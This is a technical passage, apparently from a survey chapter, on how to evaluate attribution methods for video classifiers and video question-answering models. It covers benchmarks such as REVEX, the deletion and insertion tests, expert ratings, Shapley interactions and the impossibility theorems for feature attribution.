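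Inaccurate boxes can also lower scores. On kitchen videos, the best method in Li and colleagues' pointing game scored only 9.4 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent on UCF101. They partly blame small objects and fast camera movement, which made the boxes inaccurate.

### The REVEX benchmark

Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee (2024), in *Local Agnostic Video Explanations*, compared six perturbation methods on two datasets. They later expanded it into REVEX, which compares ten methods on three classifiers (TimeSformer, TANet and TPN) and three datasets, using 30 correctly classified videos from each dataset. The ten include the original six, plus Grad-CAM and saliency tubes, which both use a network's activations. The paper reports 2,700 explanations, but Grad-CAM and saliency tubes cannot run on TimeSformer, so there can be at most 2,520.

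| Test | Best method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Video LIME | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Video LIME | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | Video RISE | 0.8 to 6.1 per cent |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues used only UCF101 for the pointing game and overlap. The best pointing-game result was 53 per cent, and mean overlap stayed below 20 per cent.

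Whether Video LIME or Video RISE is the best method therefore depends on the test. One possible reason is that RISE produces smooth maps that spread beyond the most important region. In the example with the dunk, its replay and the crowd, RISE gave the irrelevant crowd a raw score of 0.7. Such a map may leave much of the video at least partly visible, which would improve the average drop score. LIME's maps have sharper boundaries, so they can rank a few decisive regions first, which improves deletion and insertion scores.

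The benchmark also has only 30 videos, so a single video changes a success rate by 3.3 percentage points. A pointing-game result of 53 per cent (16 hits) has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 70 per cent. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because every method explains the same videos, but a lead of one or two videos is still weak evidence that one method is better.

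Correctly classified videos are also the easier cases. They work for testing whether a method can find supporting evidence, but users often want an explanation because the model made a mistake. Good results on the 30 videos may not hold for clips in which two classes compete, such as the pretended action that V-JEPA 2 misclassified.

In the first version of the study, Gaya-Morey and colleagues also measured minimal masks, the smallest masks that lower the model's confidence (deletion) or raise it (insertion) by a chosen amount. LIME and RISE did well at both, while Kernel SHAP was close behind on deletion but further behind on insertion. The method of keeping one region and hiding the rest came last throughout. The study didn't include a random ordering, so the results rank the methods but don't show how far any of them exceeded chance.

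### Testing with the same fill

REVEX uses blur both to compute the scores and to test them. The first version used black for both, which Gaya-Morey and colleagues chose deliberately for consistency. Using the same alteration for both steps makes the evaluation partly circular.

Suppose a network predicts "television" when a black square appears near the rim. Blacking out that area lowers the probability of "basketball dunk", even if the network normally ignores the area. An attribution method that uses black fill will then give the area a high score. A deletion test that also uses black fill will hide the area early, and the resulting fall in probability will count as a success. The test can't distinguish evidence that the network normally uses from a reaction to black squares.

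LIME and RISE estimate their scores from random masks, and a deletion test that uses the same fill on new masks can still show whether those estimates are good enough to predict that fill's effect on the output. It is also the correct test if the claim is only that blacking out the region lowers the output. But a claim about what the network relies on should hold for other reasonable fills too.

The choice of fill can also make comparisons between methods unfair. Video LIME is fitted to the network's outputs on blurred videos, while Grad-CAM doesn't use blurred videos. A test that uses blur therefore gives LIME an advantage that a test with black frames might remove. The effect of the fill can be large, since the failure rate of CA-SUM's attention explanations on SumMe ranged from 12 to 52 per cent depending on how the researchers altered the fragment.

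Testing with a different fill from the one used to compute the scores is an easy improvement. Li and colleagues used blur to find their masks but tested them by replacing hidden pixels with the average of the training data. A more thorough comparison would compute scores with each of several fills and test each set of scores with every fill. A method that does well only when the two fills match mostly measures the effects of the fill.

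### How reliable are the tests themselves?

Li and colleagues found that different versions of deletion and insertion ranked the same methods differently. Some versions even rated random maps above those from established methods. They therefore proposed a measure of a test's reliability, based on two assumptions:

- A map from a method with a reasonable theory behind it should beat a random map on any individual video.
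- The methods should come out in the same order from one video to the next.

Let $\rho_{pq}$ be Spearman's rank correlation between the methods' test results on videos $p$ and $q$. It is 1 if both videos put the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Let $w_p$ be the share of methods that beat a random map on video $p$. The reliability of the test is then

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho_{pq}}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}.$$

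Li and colleagues computed this for five attribution methods and a random map. Deletion was much less reliable than insertion. Changing the unit from small square patches to superpixels made deletion slightly more reliable and barely affected insertion.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the deletion test using a video from which they deleted 20 per cent of the pixels. Deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest made the video harder for a person to recognise than deleting random ones, but the network's output fell further after the random deletion. Random maps also got better deletion scores than Grad-CAM across the dataset. Li and colleagues explain this by the scattered holes that random deletion leaves, which can disrupt a network even in unimportant parts of the picture. They stopped using deletion and reported only insertion.

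The formula for $\alpha$ mainly measures whether a test ranks the methods consistently, so it gives this decision only limited support. The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel if they are the same for every video. For example, if only half of the methods beat a random map on each video, $\alpha$ is the same as if all of them did. The first assumption therefore only reduces the influence of videos on which random maps do unusually well.

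A test can rank methods consistently across videos and still be wrong. A test that always favoured smooth maps, faithful or not, would give nearly the same ranking for every video, and $\alpha$ would be close to 1. The ranking might also differ between videos for good reason, since one method may be better when a single object matters and another when the evidence is spread over the scene.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that insertion may have such a preference. The table gives insertion scores for square patches and pointing-game percentages. R50L is a recurrent network, SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the video, XRAI adds up gradient-based scores within regions, and STEP is Li and colleagues' search for a small region that is enough.

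| Method | Insertion, UCF101 subset, R(2+1)D | Insertion, UCF101 subset, R50L | Insertion, Something-Something v2 subset, R(2+1)D | Pointing game, UCF101 subset, R(2+1)D | Pointing game, UCF101 subset, R50L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 | not given | not given |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 40.9 | 33.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
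| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 48.3 | 27.3 |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 56.1 | 53.1 |

All of the methods beat the random map on insertion by a wide margin. With R50L, the four best methods score within 0.04 of one another on insertion, but their pointing-game results range from 33 to 53 per cent. STEP has the best pointing-game result on both networks, but on Something-Something v2 it scores well below Grad-CAM and XRAI on insertion.

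That last result is surprising because Something-Something actions depend on movement, and the maps from Grad-CAM and XRAI hardly change between frames. Li and colleagues suggest that R(2+1)D may rely on regions that continue through space and time rather than separate regions in particular frames. But they also observe that smooth, connected maps generally do well on insertion, because the network responds sooner to one connected area than to scattered pieces. Either could explain the result, and the insertion test can't distinguish between them. The score also depends on the unit revealed. Revealing superpixels instead of patches reduced Grad-CAM's score on Something-Something v2 from 0.54 to 0.40, while the random score barely changed.

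Li and colleagues also retrained R(2+1)D on UCF101 clips that kept only the highest-ranked pixels, whereas the remove-and-retrain test deletes them. When 5 or 10 per cent of the pixels remained, the network was clearly more accurate with STEP's selection than with any other. At 30 per cent and above, Grad-CAM came closer to STEP. Retraining removes one objection to the insertion test, but the network could have learned partly from the outline of the kept area.

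### Asking people

In the first version of their study, Gaya-Morey and colleagues asked three experts to rate 1,080 explanations. For each one, the experts saw the video, its class and the heat map, and answered "Do the highlighted regions used in the classification seem reasonable?" on a scale from −2 to 2. They didn't know which method had produced the map. RISE averaged 1.56, about one point higher than LIME. Hiding one region at a time scored close to zero, and keeping one region scored −0.68.

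*Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with the same design. Six AI experts each rated 1,080 explanations, which took them three to four hours.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Video RISE | 1.39 |
| Video LIME | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with a sliding patch | 0.37 |
| Video Kernel SHAP | 0.36 |
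| Hiding one region | −0.09 |
| Keeping one region | −0.81 |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the experts liked RISE because it tended to highlight the person performing the action and because its maps have no hard edges. Neither trait makes a map more faithful. In the first version of the study, LIME and Kernel SHAP did about as well as RISE on the deletion test, yet the experts rated RISE much higher. The ratings measure plausibility, and an expert who has seen only the video and the map cannot know what the network relied on.

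The choice of method explained 21 per cent of the variation in the 2025 ratings, while the dataset and network together explained 2 per cent. The significance tests treat the 6,480 ratings as independent, although they come from six people who judged the same maps of 60 videos. Small differences between methods are therefore less certain than the reported p-values suggest. RISE's lead over keeping one region is 2.2 points on a four-point range, which is too large for the ratings' lack of independence to matter much.

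The experts also rated explanations of YouTube clips from Kinetics-400 higher (0.49 on average) than explanations of videos from EtriActivity3D (0.10), a dataset of daily activities recorded by fixed cameras in homes. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the videos, since the important region is easier to identify in the home recordings. On this reading, people are more lenient when they aren't sure which region is important. A high average rating for a dataset might then reflect the raters' uncertainty more than the quality of the maps.

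User studies are still the right way to find out whether people can read a display or prefer a particular format. A developer could smooth LIME's maps to make them easier to look at, then repeat the deletion and insertion tests to see whether smoothing made the maps less accurate.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random values. To test this, a researcher computes attributions for the same video before and after replacing the weights. If the two maps look alike, they mostly reflect the video or the network's architecture, not what the network learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a 2018 finding that some explanation methods for image models gave similar results for trained and randomised networks. A map that neatly outlines an object can therefore be convincing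 even if it doesn't depend on the model's training.

For perturbation methods, the result depends on whether one compares the scores or the heat maps. A randomised network may give nearly the same output for every masked video, so its scores will all be close to zero, but stretching the heat map's colours would hide this. Superpixels and object tracks make the problem worse, because even random scores will form neat shapes that follow the edges of people and objects. The comparison should therefore use the raw scores, before any stretching or selection of the top regions.

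Video models are another reason to run this check. Trędowicz and colleagues study VideoMamba, a network that reads a clip as one long sequence of tokens and updates a summary as it goes. In one of its two reading directions, the first frame comes immediately before the position the classifier takes its answer from. An explanation method could therefore favour the first frame because of its position, whatever it shows. If the same preference remained after someone randomised the weights, it would have to come from the architecture or the explanation method.

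Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution is correct, because a method that highlighted the wrong regions would also pass if those regions changed with the weights. The test also requires access to the model's weights, so a user of a commercial interface can't run it. Such a user can still compute attributions for two unrelated classes on the same video, such as "basketball dunk" and "archery". If the raw scores are almost the same for both, the attributions probably don't explain either prediction.

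### Planting a known cue

Researchers can create part of an answer key by giving a network something to rely on. Suppose they add a small red square to the corner of every "archery" clip in the training data and to no other clips. A network trained on this data will probably learn that the square indicates archery. The test then has three steps:

1. Add the square to clips of other actions and remove it from archery clips, to check that the predictions follow the square.
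2. Compute attributions for clips in which the square clearly determines the prediction.
3. Record how often the square gets the highest score, and compare this with a second network whose training clips had the square at random.

The first step is essential because a network may ignore the square if the bow and the target are easier to learn. If it uses both the square and the bow, an attribution that highlights the bow isn't necessarily wrong. The best test clips therefore show other actions that the network labels "archery" only when the square is present. In these clips, the square must be responsible for the change in the prediction.

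In video, the cue can also test whether a method finds the right moment. A square that appears only in frames 5 to 8 should raise the scores of those frames and no others. To test for motion, one could add a small dot that moves left in archery clips and right in all others. The dot would look the same in every clip, so it would indicate the class only through its direction.

Synthetic videos give more control. A researcher could generate clips in which a circle and a square flash one after the other, and define the class by which flashes first. No single frame can then determine the answer, so a method that gives all the credit to one flash must be wrong. Hooker and colleagues likewise used artificial data in which they knew the useful features.

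Li and colleagues' test with added background footage is similar, but uses a normally trained network. The added frames don't show the action, so the most important frame should normally be one of the original frames. The test is easy to run on an existing model, but the network might recognise something in the added footage, and then the expected answer would be wrong.

Planted cues are usually small, distinct and easy to remove. A method that finds a red square every time may still fail when the evidence is a gradual movement or is spread across the whole scene, so finding the square is best treated as a minimum requirement.

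### Predicting the effect of new edits

A good explanation should help someone predict how the model will respond to edited videos. To test this, a researcher uses the attribution to predict how several edits will change the model's output, writes the predictions down, then applies the edits and compares the predictions with the results. Unlike the pointing game, this test doesn't require knowing which pixels matter.

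Suppose an explanation scores the ball at 0.35 and the rim at 0.30, and adds the two effects. It predicts that hiding both will lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.25. If the model instead returns 0.55, the scores were right for each object separately, but the objects provide much of the same evidence, and adding the scores counted it twice. A deletion test might not reveal this mistake, because it only uses the order of the scores.

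The test edits should differ from those that produced the scores. Using new masks with the same fill tests whether the method took enough samples. Using a new fill tests whether the scores depend on the old one. Changing the content, such as replacing the basketball with a volleyball, tests whether the explanation is useful for realistic videos. For each kind of edit, the predictions should also be more accurate than those of a simple rule based only on how much of the video has changed, since hiding more pixels usually lowers the output whatever they show.

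The same approach can test whether people benefit from an explanation. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), cited in the 2025 paper by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, found that heat maps gave people only limited help in predicting an image classifier's output for new images. In a video version, researchers could show one group a clip with its attribution and another group only the clip, then ask both what the model would predict for an edited copy and compare their answers.

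## When does a correctly computed attribution still mislead?

The ball and the rim each had a correct score, but adding the two scores gave a wrong prediction. One number per part cannot represent how the parts interact, so a better fill or more samples would not have helped.

### Frames that matter only together

In the three-fragment example, the dunk and its replay each got a Shapley value of 0.4 because either was enough for the prediction. Two frames that the model needs together can get the same values. Suppose a clip shows a cupboard door closing, and the model gives "closing something" a probability of 0.9 if it receives both the frame with the open door and the frame with the closed door, and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever frame is revealed later is credited with the full 0.8 increase, so each averages 0.4. A user who reads these values as separate contributions would expect one frame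 alone to raise the output to 0.5, but it stays at 0.1.

The table also includes a simplified version of the backpack clip, in which one frame shows the object going in and another shows it coming out. The output is the probability of "stuffing something into something", which is high only if the model receives the first frame without the second.

| Frames | Neither visible | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
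|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk, replay | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Door open, door closed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Object in, object out | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4, −0.4 | −0.8 |

The Shapley values can't distinguish the dunk from the door because they divide each interaction equally among its members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes. The interaction measure in the last column, the same one used for the ball and the rim, does distinguish them.

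An interaction can change with the rest of the video, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over every set $S$ of other parts that could be visible. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\bigl[u(S \cup \{i,j\}) - u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S \cup \{j\}) + u(S)\bigr].$$

Averaging helps when a video contains three copies of the dunk. While the third copy is visible, hiding either or both of the others changes nothing, so their interaction is zero. When the third copy is hidden, their interaction is −0.8. The index is the mean of these two values, −0.4, which indicates a redundancy that a test with the rest of the video visible would not detect.

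A negative interaction can still mean either that one fragment repeats another's evidence or that it cancels it. The replay repeats the evidence in the dunk, while the frame of the object coming out cancels the evidence in the earlier frame, yet both pairs have an interaction of −0.8. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) examined this ambiguity in models for tabular data, such as insurance records. Interaction values alone never separated the two cases, whereas a method that labels each feature by how it acts identified them with about 75 per cent accuracy.

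Oh's method compares a feature's effect on its own (keep-one, for video) with its effect in context (leave-one-out). It also measures the effect of everything else without the feature. If the feature loses its effect in context and the rest reproduces at least half of that loss, the label is "redundant". If the rest doesn't reproduce it, the label is "gated", meaning something else has switched the effect off. With a fixed fill, measuring everything else needs no extra runs, because leave-one-out already includes those videos.

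Across eight real datasets, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP values got different labels. Nearly equal scores therefore often did not mean the same behaviour, at least in tabular models. The percentages may differ for video, and they depend on how large an effect must be before it counts.

Testing every pair takes many runs. A video with 200 regions has 19,900 pairs. With Oh's shortcut, a user could first rank the regions by how strongly each interacts with all the others together, then test only the 66 pairs among the top 12.

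Another solution is to score sets of parts. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define insertion error as the gap between the real change in output when some parts appear and the change that their scores predict. If the two door frames have scores $a$ and $b$, the total error over all the ways of revealing them is

$$|a| + |b| + |0.8 - a - b|,$$

which can't be less than 0.8, whatever the scores. A single score of 0.8 for the pair, counted only when both frames are visible, reduces the error to zero. You and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for networks that build their predictions from such scores. They found that separate scores have an unavoidable error for some functions, while suitable groups have none.

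Scoring groups works better for evidence that must be combined than for evidence that repeats. The dunk and its replay require three scores, 0.8 for each and −0.8 for the pair. With twenty interchangeable frames, reproducing every output exactly would take more than a million scores, while a list of disjoint sufficient subsets would have only twenty entries.

### How the choice of parts can hide the evidence

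How an input is divided into parts can determine whether the decisive evidence appears in the explanation. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this on scanned documents in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They trained a ResNet-50 network to sort pages into 16 categories, then used LIME with black fill to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They changed the segmentation but kept the network and the pages the same.

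| Segmentation | Agreement between repeated runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, plus one region for the rest of the page | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between explanations computed with different random masks. Some of the differences between these explanations are sampling error, which unlimited samples would remove.

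The insertion scores also need careful interpretation. The score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 when the rest of the page was counted as one more region alongside the text boxes. When only the text boxes counted, the rest of the page may have stayed visible throughout the test, which would have made the test easier and raised the score.

Many of the pages have identification codes printed on them, and earlier studies had shown that networks trained on this dataset often use the codes as a shortcut to the category. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages, and explanations based on text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. Explanations based on SLIC superpixels ranked the code among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to large superpixels that merged the small code with its surroundings.

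The comparison favours the text boxes, because it covers only the 15 pages where they ranked the code first. A fairer count would also include any pages where SLIC ranked the code first and the text boxes didn't. But the result still shows that a user who saw only the SLIC explanations could have missed a shortcut on several pages.

The same thing could happen in video. If a classifier recognises archery from a channel logo in the corner, and the logo shares a region with a large patch of sky, the explanation can't single out the logo. The study tested one network on still pages, where text recognition supplies obvious units, so it doesn't show how often this happens in video or which segmentation would prevent it. Most videos have no such units, and their objects move.

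Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, found a similar dependence in photographs. They compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, masks, smoothing and scoring rules, using 1,000 photographs and three networks. They scored each combination by the gap between two curves, one from hiding the least important pixels first and the other from hiding the most important first. With thousands of random masks, LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE and a rule based on average drops all scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent. With masks that hid very few or nearly all regions instead, the average-drop rule fell from 25.6 to 14.7 per cent. Segmentation also had a significant effect. This measure uses only the order of the pixels, so rules with similar scores may still give very different amounts of credit.

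The scores also depend on which reference video the clip is compared with, even if the model handles every fill well. The players in a dunk clip may get much of the credit for "basketball dunk" if the reference is an empty court, but almost none if it is a volleyball match, because then both videos contain players. Both sets of scores can be correct, since each measures the difference from its own reference.

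### Equally accurate models can use different evidence

Two models can make similar predictions for different reasons, so good predictions don't identify a single explanation. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied this with 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They froze the features of six pretrained image networks and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated the training ten times per pretrained network, varying the random seed and how the data was divided.

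Explanations were mostly stable across the ten versions of the same architecture, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME maps and 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM maps. Agreement between different architectures was generally weak. Maps made by masking small patches of pixels had average correlations near zero, except between VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs and a correlation of 0.35.

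The networks' correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. The two VGG networks seemed to predict image quality instead of authenticity, so their maps unsurprisingly differed from those of the other networks. Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 are a better comparison because their correlations were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.63, yet their masking maps didn't agree either.

Noise may explain some of the disagreement. Computing the maps took so long that Re Depaolini and Hasson used only one trained version of each network for the masking comparison, so they couldn't check how stable masking was. The stability within architectures is also less impressive than it looks, since all ten versions shared the same frozen features.

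Re Depaolini and Hasson don't conclude that all the explanations are wrong. Two networks may rely on different parts of an image, and both attribution maps may be correct. If two video classifiers label a clip "archery", one may rely on the bow and the other on the target. Neither map would show what a person uses to recognise archery, or what a later version of either classifier will use.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents a related proof about rankings. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely on different ones, so no complete ranking can be faithful to each model and also stay the same across all of them. The preprint suggests averaging over many models, which gives interchangeable features similar scores but leaves them unranked relative to each other. That average is useful for studying a task. Explaining one particular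 model requires that model's own scores, which are likely to change if another model replaces it.

### Different methods can disagree about one model

Explanation methods can also give different results for the same model. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 trained networks and explained the average with both LIME and masking. The correlations between the LIME and masking maps were only about 0.5 to 0.6. In one of Price and Damen's clips, Shapley values were highest for a frame in which a key is visibly spinning, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients favoured the last frame.

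*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to resolve them. For the key, a user could at least hide each of the two frames in turn and see which change lowers the output more. That would answer a definite question about the clip, though it wouldn't show which method is better overall.

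### The impossibility theorem

Shapley values might seem to settle these disagreements because no other scores satisfy all their axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the axioms don't guarantee useful answers to some common questions. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The scores are complete, which is another name for the efficiency axiom. Here the starting point is the model's average output on a reference.
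- The scores are linear. If the model simply adds separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take many values near its current one, and the reference includes values farther away.
- The possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, as they do for neural networks of moderate size.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. When an attribution method has these two properties, no rule that uses only its scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model responds to changes near a feature's current value. In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1.

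The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the current input. Suppose a model's output depends only on the brightness of the ball, which is 0.8 in the clip and 0 (black) in the reference. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. One model outputs 0.90 for every brightness from 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.55 at 0, so the score is 0.35. A second model also outputs 0.55 at 0, but its output rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over the same range and equals 0.90 at 0.8. The score is again 0.35, although only the second model responds to small changes in brightness around 0.8. If the second model output 0.90 at 0 instead, the score would be zero, but the model would still respond to those small changes.

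The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that Shapley values usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, on average over a family of very simple models with one input, the sign of the score disagrees with the model's local slope at least a quarter of the time. In experiments on three image datasets, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LIME and two gradient methods all predicted the effects of small changes about as well as random guessing. On tabular data, LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about attributions made by hiding whole objects in a video.

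Most video explanations use masks with only two states per part, visible or hidden. The theorem doesn't directly cover these masks, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to discrete features only if those features take more than a few values. But a Shapley value can mislead even with two states. Suppose a model outputs 0.1 with no frames, 0.5 with frame A, 0.9 with frame B and 0.5 with both. Adding A raises the output by 0.4 when B is hidden and lowers it by 0.4 when B is visible. A's Shapley value is therefore zero, even though hiding A in the full clip raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9.

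### Asking the model directly

A user with a specific question can often test the model directly instead of computing attribution scores. For example, to find out whether a classifier would still label a clip "archery" without the logo, the user can remove the logo and run the classifier once on the edited clip.

Questions about a whole range of changes need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with $n$ random changes to one feature can avoid false alarms entirely and reach a sensitivity of

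$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that counts, and $L$ limits how fast the output can change. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a possible watermark would need about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also depends on $L$, which a user with only query access usually doesn't know.

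Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that its scores summarise real experiments. If greying out the ball lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, that result holds regardless of any theorem. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes the practical view that explanations are signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. A score used this way only needs to suggest a good next test, not explain the prediction completely.

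Users can also measure how much a finding depends on their choices by repeating the analysis with a grid and with object tracks, with different fills and references, and with new random masks. If the logo gets a high score every time, the finding is much more secure than one based on a single heat map. If its score disappears under one segmentation, the user can check whether that segmentation merged the logo with the sky.

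Agreement between methods does not prove that they are faithful, as Oh points out. Methods that hide one region at a time will all miss the same redundant evidence. A developer can also build a model to behave differently on perturbed inputs than on ordinary ones, so consistent scores don't rule out deliberate concealment.

### What to infer from a high or low score

The right conclusion depends on whether the score comes from one edit or from an average over many masks.

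| Result | What it supports | What doesn't follow | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one part causes a large drop | This edit lowers this output for this clip | The part is enough by itself, or matters in other clips | Keep only that part, then try other clips |
| A part has a high Shapley value or LIME coefficient | Showing the part tended to raise the output across the masks | Hiding it in the full clip will lower the output | Hide it alone, then with similar parts |
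| Hiding one part has almost no effect | The output survives this edit | The model ignores the part's content | Hide similar parts together |
| A part has a Shapley value or LIME coefficient near zero | Its effects were small or cancelled out across the masks | The part can be removed safely | Measure its effect alone and in the full clip |

Frames can also score low because the model's output for the chosen class is very small. Price and Damen warn that frame scores are uninformative in this case, so a user should check the size of that output before concluding that no frame matters for the class.

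A user has to test a part in many contexts to show that it is irrelevant. In a video with ten fragments, each fragment has 512 contexts, one for every combination of the other nine being hidden or visible. Running the model on all 1,024 masks covers every context for every fragment. If hiding a fragment never changes the output by more than 0.01 in any of them, the user can conclude that, under the chosen fill, it had almost no effect on that output, alone or in combination with other fragments.

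## Do these methods work for models that answer questions about video?

A model that answers questions about video takes text as well as frames, and it returns text. Hiding a frame and running the model again still works, but the user has to turn the answer into a number, and attribution is now divided between the frames and the words of the question and any answer options. Both changes affect how important the video seems.

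### Turning an answer into a number

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest case. The model chooses among options labelled A to E, and before writing a letter it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pollard and Wray use the logit of the correct letter as the output to explain. If the model writes more than a letter, they look for an option letter in the reply and use the logits at that position.

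A free-form answer has no such letter. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, instead measure how probable the original answer remains after the input changes. If $y$ is the original answer, with $\ell$ tokens, and $x$ the altered input, the output to explain is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

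where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The model doesn't write a new answer here. It only rates the old one.

A user who receives only text can have the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original, usually by the cosine similarity of vectors that represent the answers. But "the player makes the dunk" and "the player misses the dunk" may get similar vectors, while a harmless rewording may look like a change in meaning. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried a model that estimates whether one answer implies the other, which is better suited to such cases. Some of their text-only measures gave explanations close to those based on probabilities, but the researchers worked with written documents, not video.

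| Output to score | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct letter | Logits for the answer letters | Works only for multiple-choice questions |
| Probability of the original answer | Token probabilities for an answer the user supplies | Doesn't show what the model would have answered instead |
| Similarity of two answers | Text only | Depends on the similarity measure and on wording |

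Closed interfaces differ in what they withhold. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces don't provide gradients or attention weights. Some also withhold logits, and others return them only for the most likely tokens, so the letter of the correct answer may be missing. Even an interface that returns probabilities for the model's own words may not give the probability of an answer the user supplies.

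Another problem is that language models often sample their words, so the same input can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, hiding an irrelevant frame can appear to change the answer. Running the model several times on the unaltered video shows how much its answers vary by chance.

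### Frames against words

In their October 2025 study, Pollard and Wray scored frames and words together, counting each number and punctuation mark as a word. They hid frames by setting their pixels or features to zero, and words by replacing them with blank space. They tested six models on 50 questions from EgoSchema (three-minute first-person videos) and 60 each from HD-EPIC (kitchen recordings), MVBench (short clips) and LVBench (videos that average just over an hour).

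They summarise the scores in two ways. Let $\phi_i$ be the Shapley value of part $i$ for the correct answer's logit, and let $V$, $Q$ and $A$ be the sets of parts in the video, the question and the answer options. The modality contribution of the video is its share of the total magnitude:

$$\mathrm{MC}_V = \frac{\sum_{i \in V}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in V \cup Q \cup A}|\phi_i|}.$$

A modality with many parts can get a large share just by adding up many small values. The per-feature contribution therefore compares the average magnitudes:

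$$\mathrm{PFC}_V = \frac{M_V}{M_V + M_Q + M_A}, \qquad M_V = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}|\phi_i|,$$

with $M_Q$ and $M_A$ defined in the same way. On either measure, equal contributions would give each modality one third.

The table gives the results for EgoSchema, with the three values in the order video, question, answer options.

| Model | Frames | Modality contribution | Per-feature contribution | Accuracy |
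|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09, 0.33, 0.58 | 0.31, 0.46, 0.23 | 0.20 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 | 0.36 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11, 0.18, 0.71 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.48 | 0.72 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.36, 0.57 | 0.48 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30, 0.14, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.40, 0.46 | 0.70 |

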